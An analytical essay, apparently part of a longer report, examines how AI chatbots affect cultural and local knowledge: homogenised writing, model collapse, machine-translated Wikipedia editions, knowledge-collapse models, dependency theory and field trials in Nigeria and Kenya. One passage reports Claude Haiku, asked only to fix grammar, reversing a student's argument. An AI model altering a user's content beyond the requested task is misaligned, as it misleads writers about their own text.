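These audits compare models with surveys, documented norms or the judgement of researchers. None of them uses the judgement of people such as the Neeruganti elders on whether an answer about their own work is right. Perera, Vidanaarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Indigenous peoples and artificial intelligence*, reviewed research published between 2012 and January 2023. They found work on using AI to promote indigenous knowledge, on the risks to indigenous communities, and on what AI developers could learn from that knowledge. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period, so their review can't show how accurate chatbots are.

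The exams in INCLUDE-2.0 suggest that models really are ignorant about some places, including Ghana, but examiners wrote the answer keys. A better test for the lakes of Bengaluru would have several elders set the problems, such as whether to open a sluice after two days of rain when the next lake down is nearly full. The elders would then mark answers from models, engineers and other elders without knowing who or what produced each one. The extent of the elders' disagreement would show how much certainty a good answer should express.

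Tests of what models know about a culture would sometimes have to give credit for not answering. If a community restricts a song to initiated members, it is a failure for a model to recite it correctly, and better for it to say that it doesn't know the song or that the song is not for everyone. A test that rewarded only accuracy would encourage developers to build models that disclose restricted knowledge.

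## What use does to writing, judgement and the written record

The clearest evidence that people carry a model's defaults into their own work comes from experiments that compare people writing with a model's help to people writing without it.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly selected participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with the Tab key. The researchers gave the model no information about where each writer lived. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

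On average, Indians accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions in each task and Americans 19 per cent. Across all tasks, the participants accepted 12.3 per cent of the suggestions they saw. The per-task average is higher because it gives a text with five suggestions the same weight as one with fifty, and people who saw many suggestions evidently accepted a smaller share of them. The share of the finished text that came from the model is a better guide to influence. It was 53 per cent of the characters for Indians and 42 per cent for Americans.

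To compare the texts, Agarwal and colleagues turned each one into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. They calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of lists, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They also trained a simple program to predict whether an Indian or an American had written a text.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
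|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Program's accuracy, all four tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Program's accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indians who wrote about Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
| Indians who chose sushi | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |

Some increase in similarity was inevitable because one model wrote about half of everybody's text. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared Indians who had the model's suggestions with Americans who wrote unaided, and the reverse. The suggestions moved Indians' writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small. The significance test for the main comparison also treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote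 them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

The drop in accuracy on emails suggests that the model changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about, because an email asking for leave seldom mentions a dish or a festival. The evidence that it changed people's choices is much weaker. If one Indian in twelve would have picked sushi anyway, there would still be about a one in eight chance that nobody in a group of 24 picked it.

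The most telling differences are in the descriptions. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while another, with suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets, gifts and family gatherings. An unaided account of biryani described the Malabar style, with nutmeg in the recipe and date chutney on the side, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". Vashistha complained to Axios about this formula. Agarwal and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often such details disappeared.

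### Drafts, arguments and accents

Non-Western models can also have this effect. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first unaided and could edit a draft for each of the other two, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic. Sakai and colleagues counted apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words. The unaided Japanese emails had more of these markers than the unaided American ones. The table shows how the count changed when the employees used a draft.

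| Writers | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups' writing moved towards whichever draft they had, and moved furthest when the draft differed from their usual style. On average, more than 85 per cent of the words in the finished emails came from the draft, which may be enough to explain both results. The emails stayed close to their drafts, so the people whose usual style was least like the draft had the furthest to move.

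The experiment probably overstates what happens in offices. Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts with the greatest contrast in style and analysed only people who had asked for both. Of the Japanese participants, 96.6 per cent did so, compared with 64.0 per cent of the Americans, some of whom said they wanted to sound genuine or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. The three models that produced the drafts also wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, so a Japanese employee would usually start from a draft closer to local manners than the direct one in the experiment.

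Americans' drift towards Japanese politeness is hard to call colonisation. In both experiments, people keep much of the text a model offers them, so the direction of the drift depends on whose habits that text follows. The defaults described in earlier sections therefore matter more.

Models can also change what a text argues. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of a model was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took no side. The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Those with no firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write the essay, which would explain some of the increase.

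In a second test, Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for such cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku was told to correct only the grammar, but it changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the opposite. The expert's comments often dealt with content, so the models had conflicting instructions. Even so, a writer who asked for help with grammar would not expect the argument to change.

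Some of the flattening of style happened before chatbots. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained programs to identify researchers' first language from their papers' abstracts, choosing among eight groups that included American and British English. The better program was right for 72.8 per cent of abstracts published up to 2015 and 63.3 per cent of those from 2023 to 2025, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. Most of the decline had appeared by 2016 to 2022, when neural machine translation spread, and the further fall after ChatGPT was too small to distinguish from chance.

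The emerging common style isn't simply that of native English speakers. Europeans now use articles such as "the" less often, which brings them closer to East Asian writers. When Utami and Sasano had recent models rewrite the abstracts, traces of the writers' first languages faded more than they had over the whole period, so heavier use of such models could speed up the change.

Repeated use need not wear the differences away altogether. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model writers who each settle at a mixture of their preferred style and the model's:

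final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the pressure to conform. Suppose one writer prefers 2 apologies per 1,000 words, another prefers 8, and the model uses 4. With λ at 0.5, the writers settle at 3 and 6, which halves the gap between them from 6 to 3. If the developer keeps retraining the model on what the two write, the model eventually moves to 5 and the writers to 3.5 and 6.5, so the gap stays at 3. On this account, retraining moves the norm without narrowing the range any further, and the range disappears only if λ is 1. Writers may still conform more than is good for everyone, because each gains clarity and ignores what others lose when a distinctive style disappears.

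This evidence is about texts, and none of these experiments tested what people knew about their subject afterwards. An Indian who accepts a sentence about lights and sweets still knows who Laxmi is. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with a model that favoured one side moved people's own views towards that side. A concept that someone has used since childhood is probably harder to shift than an opinion. Readers may lose more than writers, since a child who learned about Diwali only from the assisted texts would never learn about the worship.

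### Whether people trust a model over an elder

Critics also fear that people will believe a chatbot over someone nearby who knows better. The experiments above do not test this, because no participant had to choose between a model and a local expert.

The Aeon essay describes something similar. While the family argued about the father's tumour, the author spent days reading online and sided with the hospital. The father ignored the web and took the herbs. The author later wondered whether it had been too easy to accept the authority of digital sources. But those sources agreed with the doctors and with the author's sister, who is also a doctor, so trust in the web is hard to separate from trust in medicine.

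In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that ordinary people making numerical estimates gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Professionals with forecasting experience gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did. If the same is true in farming or medicine, young people with little experience would be more likely than elders to defer to a chatbot. But these experiments tested numerical estimates, and the results may not apply to practical decisions such as whether to open a sluice.

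Institutions sometimes choose which knowledge a chatbot draws on before any user asks a question. The Aeon essay describes a chatbot that serves more than 8 million farmers in four countries in Asia and Africa. It relies mostly on government advice and material from international development organisations. A senior leader on the project acknowledged that it leaves out many local practices that might work, because the research literature doesn't document them. The essay attributes this to liability, since an organisation can defend research-backed advice if something goes wrong. A farmer who follows the chatbot's advice may therefore never learn that a local alternative existed.

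Models may also change the criteria people use to judge knowledge. Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for a leading AI conference, about 21 per cent of which were AI-generated by one estimate. The AI-generated reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance than human reviews did, and their scores were one point higher on average. Reviewers who use AI may also differ from those who don't in other ways, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

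Researchers could test deference directly by giving farmers conflicting advice from a chatbot and an experienced neighbour, on questions whose answers will be known by harvest. The neighbour should be right in some cases and the chatbot in others. Following a chatbot that is right about a crop disease is good judgement, so researchers should measure how often farmers follow it when the neighbour is right.

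### How model text returns to the training data

Text written with models ends up on the web, where crawlers collect it for later training sets. Chatbots that search the web as they answer can reuse it sooner. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which simulates this shorter route, adds that text written entirely by a person can also feed the loop. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about the list, the selection is still the model's, and no AI detector would notice. Writers who all consult Google's top results can also narrow the range of what gets written, but AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

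A rare view can disappear by chance when models learn from text written by earlier models. Suppose that one text in 100 contains the view and that the next model learns from a random sample of 100 texts. The chance that none of them contains it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that model then writes all the text for its successor, the lost view cannot come back. If the view survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the second. The overall chance of losing it within two rounds is about 53 per cent.

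With a sample of 1,000 texts, the chance of losing the view in the first round falls to about 1 in 23,000. Real training sets are far larger, so chance alone is very unlikely to remove a view found in 1 per cent of texts. But a practice described on one page in a billion has the same 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of a billion pages.

A consistent bias can do more damage, because a larger sample doesn't reduce it. In the earlier example of post-training, an explanation found in 10 per cent of the data appeared in only about 4 per cent of the answers. If the next model were trained only on those answers and its post-training had the same bias, the share would fall to about 1.5 per cent, and after a third round to about 0.6 per cent.

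Researchers call the resulting damage model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each version of a small language model on text generated by the previous version. The ninth version responded to a passage about medieval English church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Rare material disappears long before the output turns to nonsense. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that communities whose languages have little digital text would therefore suffer first and most severely. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites earlier research in which feedback loops disproportionately damaged the representation of minority groups.

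These results depend on new text replacing the old. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if developers keep the original data and add model text to it. In the example of 100 texts, the one original text with the rare view stays in the collection, so the next model always has a chance to learn from it. Keeping the original data is also closer to how developers work, since archives such as Common Crawl keep their old pages.

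Researchers still disagree about how much human text a model needs. According to *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), a model's error stays within bounds when data accumulate, even as the human share shrinks towards zero. Researchers it quotes hold that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. Part of the disagreement seems to be about whether collapse means that errors grow without limit or that a model ends up worse than it would have been with human text alone.

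For local knowledge, the more important question is how often users encounter a rare view. Suppose one of 100 original texts contains such a view. If a developer adds 100 model texts in each of nine rounds and none of them mentions it, the original text remains, but it is now one in 1,000. A user who doesn't ask for the view will hardly ever see it.

### Wikipedia in small languages

Keeping old data helps least where there was little to begin with, as some small editions of Wikipedia show. In September 2025 the journalist Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the Greenlandic edition, often with machine translation. Kenneth Wehr, who managed it, deleted most of the articles and eventually asked for the edition to close, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed. Judah also spoke to volunteers on editions in four African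 languages, who could read those languages and estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations.

Wikipedia is one of the largest sources of online text in many small languages, so developers train translation tools on it. A tool that has learned another tool's errors from Wikipedia then produces more articles with the same errors. Quality filters that treat Wikipedia as a model of good writing would accept these articles. As with pages that software mislabels, the bad text can soon outnumber the genuine text in a small language.

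Better translation would fix the grammar but not the choice of subjects. A perfect Greenlandic translation of the English Wikipedia would contain only what English-language editors thought worth recording, which probably includes little of what Greenlanders know about sea ice.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Model collapse happens to models. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asks when something similar could happen to people, who can choose where they get their information. He represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the two tails. A simulation then runs as follows:

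1. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn the traditional way, through AI, or not at all. The traditional way draws from the whole curve. AI is cheaper but draws only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average.
2. The latest 100 draws make up public knowledge. People earn more the closer their draw moves public knowledge to the true curve, so a find in a neglected tail pays well.
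3. People look at recent rewards and adjust their estimate of what each source is worth.
4. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and takes existing public knowledge to be all there is.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the true curve on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI cost the same as traditional learning, 0.22 when it was 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half the price. By his calculation, public knowledge was 2.3 times as far from the truth with the 20 per cent discount as with no discount.

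These figures depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that AI only supplies knowledge from the middle of the curve, a little over half of the total. When Peterson let it draw from within two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. Chatbots can explain the Akan concept of *okra* when asked, so the narrower setting understates what they can supply, though it may fairly reflect what users see by default. The second assumption is that each generation mistakes the knowledge it inherits for all the knowledge there is. Without generational change, public knowledge lost some of its tails and then stayed stable.

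In the simulation, neglected knowledge also becomes more valuable, which works against collapse. The renewed demand for the Neeruganti elders' advice in Bengaluru is an example. Peterson found that public knowledge held up better when people noticed such rewards quickly. His simulation, though, always keeps the rare knowledge in the tails available, whereas in practice demand cannot bring back unwritten knowledge after its last holder dies. The Aeon essay describes Dharan Ashok, an architect who revives traditional building techniques in India. He had hoped to learn how to make a particular limestone-based brick, but the last artisan who knew how had died.

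A second theoretical model, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, leads to a similar warning through a different mechanism. In this model, people need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of their own situation. Working something out for themselves teaches them about their situation and adds a little to the shared knowledge. AI advice about their situation removes much of the reason to make that effort. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes a tipping point in this kind of model, below which shared knowledge and the incentive to learn decline together. In such a model, the net effect of AI is positive when it is moderately accurate but becomes negative when it is very accurate.

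Making models better at local questions may therefore not solve the problem. A chatbot that gave farmers excellent advice about their own fields could leave them with less reason to learn from their neighbours. But this result is theoretical, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that shared knowledge collapses only if AI is precise enough and people sharply cut back their own efforts in response. Under other settings of the same theoretical model, capable AI and a healthy stock of shared knowledge coexist.

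### Is the range of claims shrinking?

If models offered a narrower range of claims every year, Peterson's warning would be more pressing. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured that range for 27 models, the oldest from late 2022. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to the models, had another model split the answers into 70 million separate claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated the effective number of different claims:

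effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If four groups each contain a quarter of the claims, the effective number is 4. If one group contains 97 per cent and the other three contain 1 per cent each, the effective number is about 1.2, although all four groups are still present.

The range widened over the three years in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic. The top 40 Google results for the same topics averaged 3,110, or 18.7 per cent more. Models did better when they could draw on search results, but that advantage could disappear if the results came mostly from models.

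The trend is evidence against a steady narrowing. However, Wright and colleagues measured the variety of claims without checking whether they were true, so a model that invented more would score higher. They also chose topics with reasonably full English Wikipedia articles, which leaves out the obscure subjects where knowledge is most likely to be lost. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. Both findings can be true, because the range of model output can grow and still be small.

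The results by country fit the critics' concern better. For topics tied to eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries, and the local ones significantly more for none. All the questions were in English. Asking in the local language might reduce the gap, since Romanou and colleagues found that models answered questions about particular places better in the questions' original language. But a student who asks in English about another country's history will mostly get the version that already exists in English.

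## Whether using foreign AI deepens dependency

Critics finally argue that whole societies come to need AI tools that companies abroad own, price and change. A student in Accra who gets an English-language version of Ghana's history from a chatbot can still go to a library, but on this view a society has no such alternative. Ghana also imports most of its phones and all its airliners, though, and few people call that colonisation. Whether AI is different depends on what "dependency" means.

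### What dependency theorists meant

In the 1950s and 1960s, many economists expected poor countries to develop through the same stages as western Europe and the United States. Cardoso and Faletto (1979) rejected this in *Dependency and development in Latin America*, because Latin American economies had joined the world market as suppliers of raw materials to countries that were already ahead. These economies therefore held a different position in the same system, and copying Europe's earlier steps would not move them out of that position.

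The two sociologists distinguished dependence from poverty. They used "underdevelopment" to describe how varied a country's production is, and "dependence" to describe who controls the decisions. In extreme cases, decisions about a country's production are made "in terms of the growth and interests of the developed economies". Argentina and Brazil had begun to make their own industrial machinery, but foreign companies still controlled much of their industry. China, Cuba and Yugoslavia had gained some control over their own decisions without becoming rich.

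Structural dependency is a lasting relation in which decisions made in one society condition the development of another, which can neither influence those decisions nor easily leave the relation. Some groups within the dependent society also support it. Latin American landowners and exporters, for example, profited from selling to Britain and used their political power to preserve the arrangement. Cardoso and Faletto therefore refused to treat dependence as an "external variable", something that foreigners simply do to a country.

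In *The Consumption of Dependency Theory in the United States*, Cardoso later complained about how American academics had used the theory. Some thought that economic growth in a dependent country refuted the theory, but Cardoso held that growth and dependence can coexist. Others said that a growing country was "interdependent" with its partners. Cardoso replied that the rich countries still kept the most dynamic industries, including the development of new technology. The same disagreement has resurfaced over AI. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies what it depends on at each layer of the technology and buys from several suppliers. Cardoso's objection would presumably still apply if the rich countries continued to design the technology.

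Cardoso also disliked placing countries on a scale from dependence to independence, because a score leaves out the struggles between groups that keep the relation going or end it. His warning is fair, but a health ministry deciding whether to buy an American product needs some way to tell whether the purchase will leave it dependent, and a theory that no observation could contradict would not help.

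### Dependency in knowledge

The Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji applied a similar idea to research. His *Knowledge of Africa, Knowledge by Africans* (2008) describes African scholarship as "extraverted", or turned outwards. Scholars too often choose subjects that interest Western readers and publish in journals outside Africa. Even the journals published in Africa have more readers elsewhere. Scholars hold a "vertical" discussion with colleagues in the North instead of a "horizontal" one with other Africans, and they write in languages that most people in their own countries cannot read. Akoleowo's *Extraversion, Scientific Dependency and the Democratisation of Knowledge* describes this scientific dependency as an attitude in which scholars rely on Northern universities to decide what is relevant and valid.

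Hountondji's model for African researchers is German research on Africa. German scholars write in their own language, mainly for one another, about questions that matter to them, and foreigners translate what they find useful. He wants African researchers to stay engaged with scholarship elsewhere, taking possession of what others have learned about Africa and using it to answer questions that African societies ask.

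On this view, using an American model such as ChatGPT does not in itself make a laboratory in Kumasi dependent. If local farmers posed the research question, the laboratory's work could be more self-reliant than that of a laboratory that uses a Ghanaian model but follows a foreign funder's agenda.

Alatas (2008), in *Intellectual and Structural Challenges to Academic Dependency*, adapts the economists' definition more directly. Some scholarly communities expand by their own criteria, while others can do so only as a reflection of that expansion, usually to their cost. The Malaysian sociologist lists six things on which they can depend:

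- ideas
- the media that carry ideas, such as journals
- the technology of education
- aid for research and teaching
- investment in education
- demand in the richer countries for their skills

Alatas notes that Japan is an economic power but peripheral as a producer of social science, so wealth alone does not end academic dependency. Such dependency does not require force either. His father, the sociologist Syed Hussein Alatas, wrote that scholars in former colonies had accepted Western dominance "willingly with confident enthusiasm", and he called the result the "captive mind". He defined this as uncritical imitation, so the term does not cover an African or Asian scholar who adopts a Western theory after thinking it through. Wiredu's test of due reflection also allows for such adoption.

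A chatbot can cover the first three items on the list at once. A university used to get its theories, journals and teaching materials from separate suppliers, and could drop one without losing the others. If it teaches with ChatGPT, one company supplies the explanation, the medium and the teaching tool.

### When reliance becomes dependency

Ghana's Akosombo Dam, which opened in the 1960s, shows the difference between relying on foreigners and depending on them. *Towards Ethical and Responsible AI* (Abraham, 2025) gives it as an example of imported technology that was supposed to make a new state independent. Ghana's reliance on foreign contractors ended when they finished building the dam, but a long-term agreement committed the country to selling much of the electricity at a very low price to Valco, an American-owned aluminium smelter. Ghana did not get substantially better terms until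 the 1980s.

Four signs would suggest that reliance on AI has turned into dependency:

- Users have no adequate substitute.
- Leaving costs more the longer they stay.
- They lose the ability to do the work themselves.
- They have no say over the terms.

The second sign affects how much a supplier can charge. Suppose a hospital could get an equally good service elsewhere for $10,000 a year, but moving its records and retraining its staff would cost $15,000. Spread over three years, the move costs $5,000 a year, so the current supplier can charge almost $15,000 a year before the hospital would save money by leaving. If the hospital then builds more of its work around the product and the cost of moving rises to $60,000, the supplier can charge almost $30,000 a year for the same service.

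The signs of dependency matter most in combination. Hardly any chatbot subscribers have a say over the price, but a subscriber who can quickly switch to an equally good service is an ordinary customer.

### Who controls each layer

Control is most concentrated in chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of that capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Europe, India, Japan, Africa and the rest of the world share the remaining 18 per cent or so.

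A simple version of dependency theory doesn't easily explain TSMC's position. Taiwan was a Japanese colony until 1945 and was still poor in the 1950s. Critics of the theory have long cited Taiwan and South Korea as countries that grew rich by trading with richer ones. American companies now depend on TSMC to make the chips they design, while Taiwan depends on their orders, so each side has something to withhold. Kenya supplies the chip industry with nothing nearly as hard to replace.

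Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the AI computing power in the world's data centres at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This estimate, from Epoch AI, is based on purchases by major buyers and does not cover every owner. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions counted (clusters of large data centres) had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, leaving about 160 countries with none. Only 24 of the 33 had the equipment to train models.

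A country does not necessarily control the data centres on its soil. American and Chinese laws can oblige companies to hand over data wherever they store it. People in a country with no AI data centre can still use a chatbot over the internet, but they are much worse off if they want to train a model or if the connection fails.

Users have more choice among models. American companies sell the leading ones, and Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But a developer whose app calls one company's model can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code and retesting the app.

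A country choosing an AI model is mostly choosing between foreign suppliers. Cardoso and Faletto described how Latin America moved from dependence on Britain to dependence on the United States. The new partner wanted different things, and the change strengthened some local groups and weakened others, but the important decisions still depended on interests abroad. A government that can threaten to replace an American model with a Chinese one has some bargaining power but no say in how either model is made.

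Local companies have the most control over the application layer. They can choose its users, language, questions and warnings, even if they rent the underlying model.

AI companies rely on people in poorer countries for data work, but a company can move this work far more easily than the workers can find another buyer. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped operating in Kenya at short notice. The workers who lost their income had depended on foreign demand for their skills, which is the last item on Alatas's list.

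### When somebody abroad changes the terms

Suppliers and their governments do sometimes change who may use a product, and what users can do about it varies a great deal.

| Date | What changed | What users abroad could do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models | Move to Chinese models, whose makers offered help with switching |
| January to May 2025 | The US government announced caps on AI chips for most countries, then dropped the plan before the caps took effect | Lobby Washington or buy early |
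| July 2025 | Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it | Nayara sued in Delhi and turned to an Indian email provider; Microsoft restored the services within days |
| January 2026 | The US government agreed to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China | Chinese buyers could seek chips that had been off limits |
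| February 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a popular older model, from ChatGPT | Use a newer model or another company's |

Nayara lost email, which is easy to replace, and it could go to court. The case is still instructive because an American company cut off an Indian one over a European decision that India had no part in.

GPT-4o's retirement affected a user in Ohio as much as one in Lagos. Customers everywhere commonly have no say over the products they use, so this is weak evidence of dependency between countries. The chip caps are stronger evidence, because the US government drew up different terms for different countries. India, Kenya and Nigeria were due to face limits without having been accused of anything, and Kenyans, unlike Americans, could not vote out the officials responsible.

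China's experience with chips shows how hard it is to replace a supplier at the most concentrated layer. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Some of the evidence comes from customs records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

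The legal alternative is to make chips at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. If a country with China's industry, money and engineers cannot replace Nvidia within a few years, Ghana could not either.

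Chinese developers who lost access to OpenAI's models, by contrast, could switch to other models almost at once. So the claim that a country "depends on foreign AI" can be true of its chips and largely false of its chatbots. These cases show that users do lose access, but not how likely this is for a school or clinic in Accra, which has far less reason than a Chinese laboratory to worry about American export controls.

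### What one review of 50 studies can show

Abraham, an information systems researcher at Lancaster University, reviewed 50 studies on AI ethics in formerly colonised countries, selected from 2,432 unique search records. Abraham concludes that these studies show structural dependency, algorithmic colonialism and the erasure of local knowledge.

The review's selection rules made that conclusion hard to avoid. Its search terms included "technological dependency", "digital colonialism" and "AI exploitation", and studies had to draw on postcolonial, decolonial, critical social or related theory. A randomised trial by economists of an AI tutor in Nigeria would probably have been excluded, whatever it found. The review is a useful guide to what postcolonial scholars argue about AI, but it cannot show how often imported AI leaves people dependent.

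Abraham presents the theoretical commitment as deliberate and acknowledges that reviewing only English-language work under-represents French- and Portuguese-speaking Africa. The review also favoured journals with an impact factor above one, a measure based on how often other articles cite them, but Abraham made exceptions because such measures favour Northern publishers. It seems hard, even in a study of dependency, to avoid relying on the North's standard of good research.

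Whether foreign AI deepens dependency also depends on how dependency is defined. Abraham uses "dependency" for reliance on imported infrastructure and norms, and "domination" for the power to restrict other people's choices at will. Anyone who rents an American server is dependent by the first definition, even a company that could leave next week. The second is closer to what Cardoso and Faletto meant by dependency. The review argues that African users would have few options if Northern companies changed their terms or restricted access. This seems true of chips, but the review is probably too pessimistic about chatbots.

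### What 45 developers said

Abraham, Sutanto and colleagues, in *AI Ethical Challenges*, interviewed 45 AI developers in West Africa. Abraham's thesis, which includes the study, gives the countries as Nigeria and Ghana. The researchers chose 15 experts, who recommended another 30 people from Google's developer groups in the region. New themes had stopped appearing by the 38th interview. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and sorted the labels into four themes, listed here with the number of passages they recorded for each:

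- power in AI development (104)
- colonisation through data and algorithms (101)
- imitation of foreign technology (76)
- lack of representation and decolonisation (99)

Many of the developers said they adapted other people's products for local customers. "We always use their APIs, datasets, and ethics checklists," one said. (An API lets one program use another.) Another said everything ran on Amazon's or Google's cloud, which was expensive. Several complained that clients sent the serious modelling abroad. "We are good enough to clean the data, not to analyse it," one said. This resembles Alatas's division between those who theorise and those who gather facts.

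Some of the imported products worked badly. A chatbot misunderstood local accents, and a program that classified texts by mood marked ordinary expressions as negative. An app for detecting depression from speech failed because, its developer said, people there express distress differently.

The testimony about funding is the most relevant to dependency. One developer said that funders' frameworks did not cover local problems such as land conflicts and market fraud, but that anyone who ignored them would get no funding. Another described calls for proposals that specified a solution, such as facial recognition, before anyone had asked what a community needed. This is almost exactly Hountondji's complaint, and it is first-hand evidence that some developers have little say over the terms on which they work.

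The developers also complained about conditions at home, including power cuts, outdated university courses and politicians who knew little about computers. Clients in Nigeria preferred foreigners because they feared that a Nigerian might sell their data. Unfair treatment and political resistance, which includes being taken for a fraudster, was one of the study's two most common labels, with 26 passages. Colonial history may have contributed to some of this, and Cardoso and Faletto would count local clients' preference for foreign suppliers as part of the dependent relation. But a lack of electricity would make it hard for a laboratory to train a model even if Google did not exist.

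Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through Google's groups may have skewed the sample towards people who work with American platforms. This could bias the findings in either direction, because such people may rely on Google more than other developers do and may also think better of it. The researchers used postcolonial theory to interpret the later stage of coding, so the word "colonisation" in the themes is often their own. The themes sometimes match the quotations only loosely. In the table of sample quotations, the example for imitation of foreign technology is instead a warning that what people see every day could distort their beliefs.

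A more basic limit of the design is that the researchers did not measure what the developers could do before foreign AI arrived or compare them with similar developers who used local tools. One developer said, "We are losing our way of solving problems," and may well be right. Another learned deep learning from YouTube and Coursera because the universities taught old material, so foreign platforms also taught skills that people could not learn nearby. Interviews can uncover both effects but cannot show which is larger.

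### What people gained in field trials

Trials that assign a tool at random can measure its effects much better. Three of the best known took place in Nigeria and Kenya.

In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested after-school English sessions in which first-year senior secondary students used Microsoft Copilot with teachers' guidance. In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. At 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Robert Korom and colleagues worked with OpenAI to study a GPT-4o tool that checked clinicians' notes and warned of possible mistakes.

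| Trial | Comparison group | Average effect | How the gains varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian students, six weeks | Students without the sessions | English scores up by 0.23 standard deviations | Larger for girls and for students who started ahead |
| 640 Kenyan business owners | Owners with a standard business guide | No clear change in business performance | Stronger businesses did about 15% better, weaker ones about 8% worse |
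| Kenyan clinics, 39,849 visits | Clinicians without the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | No clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards |

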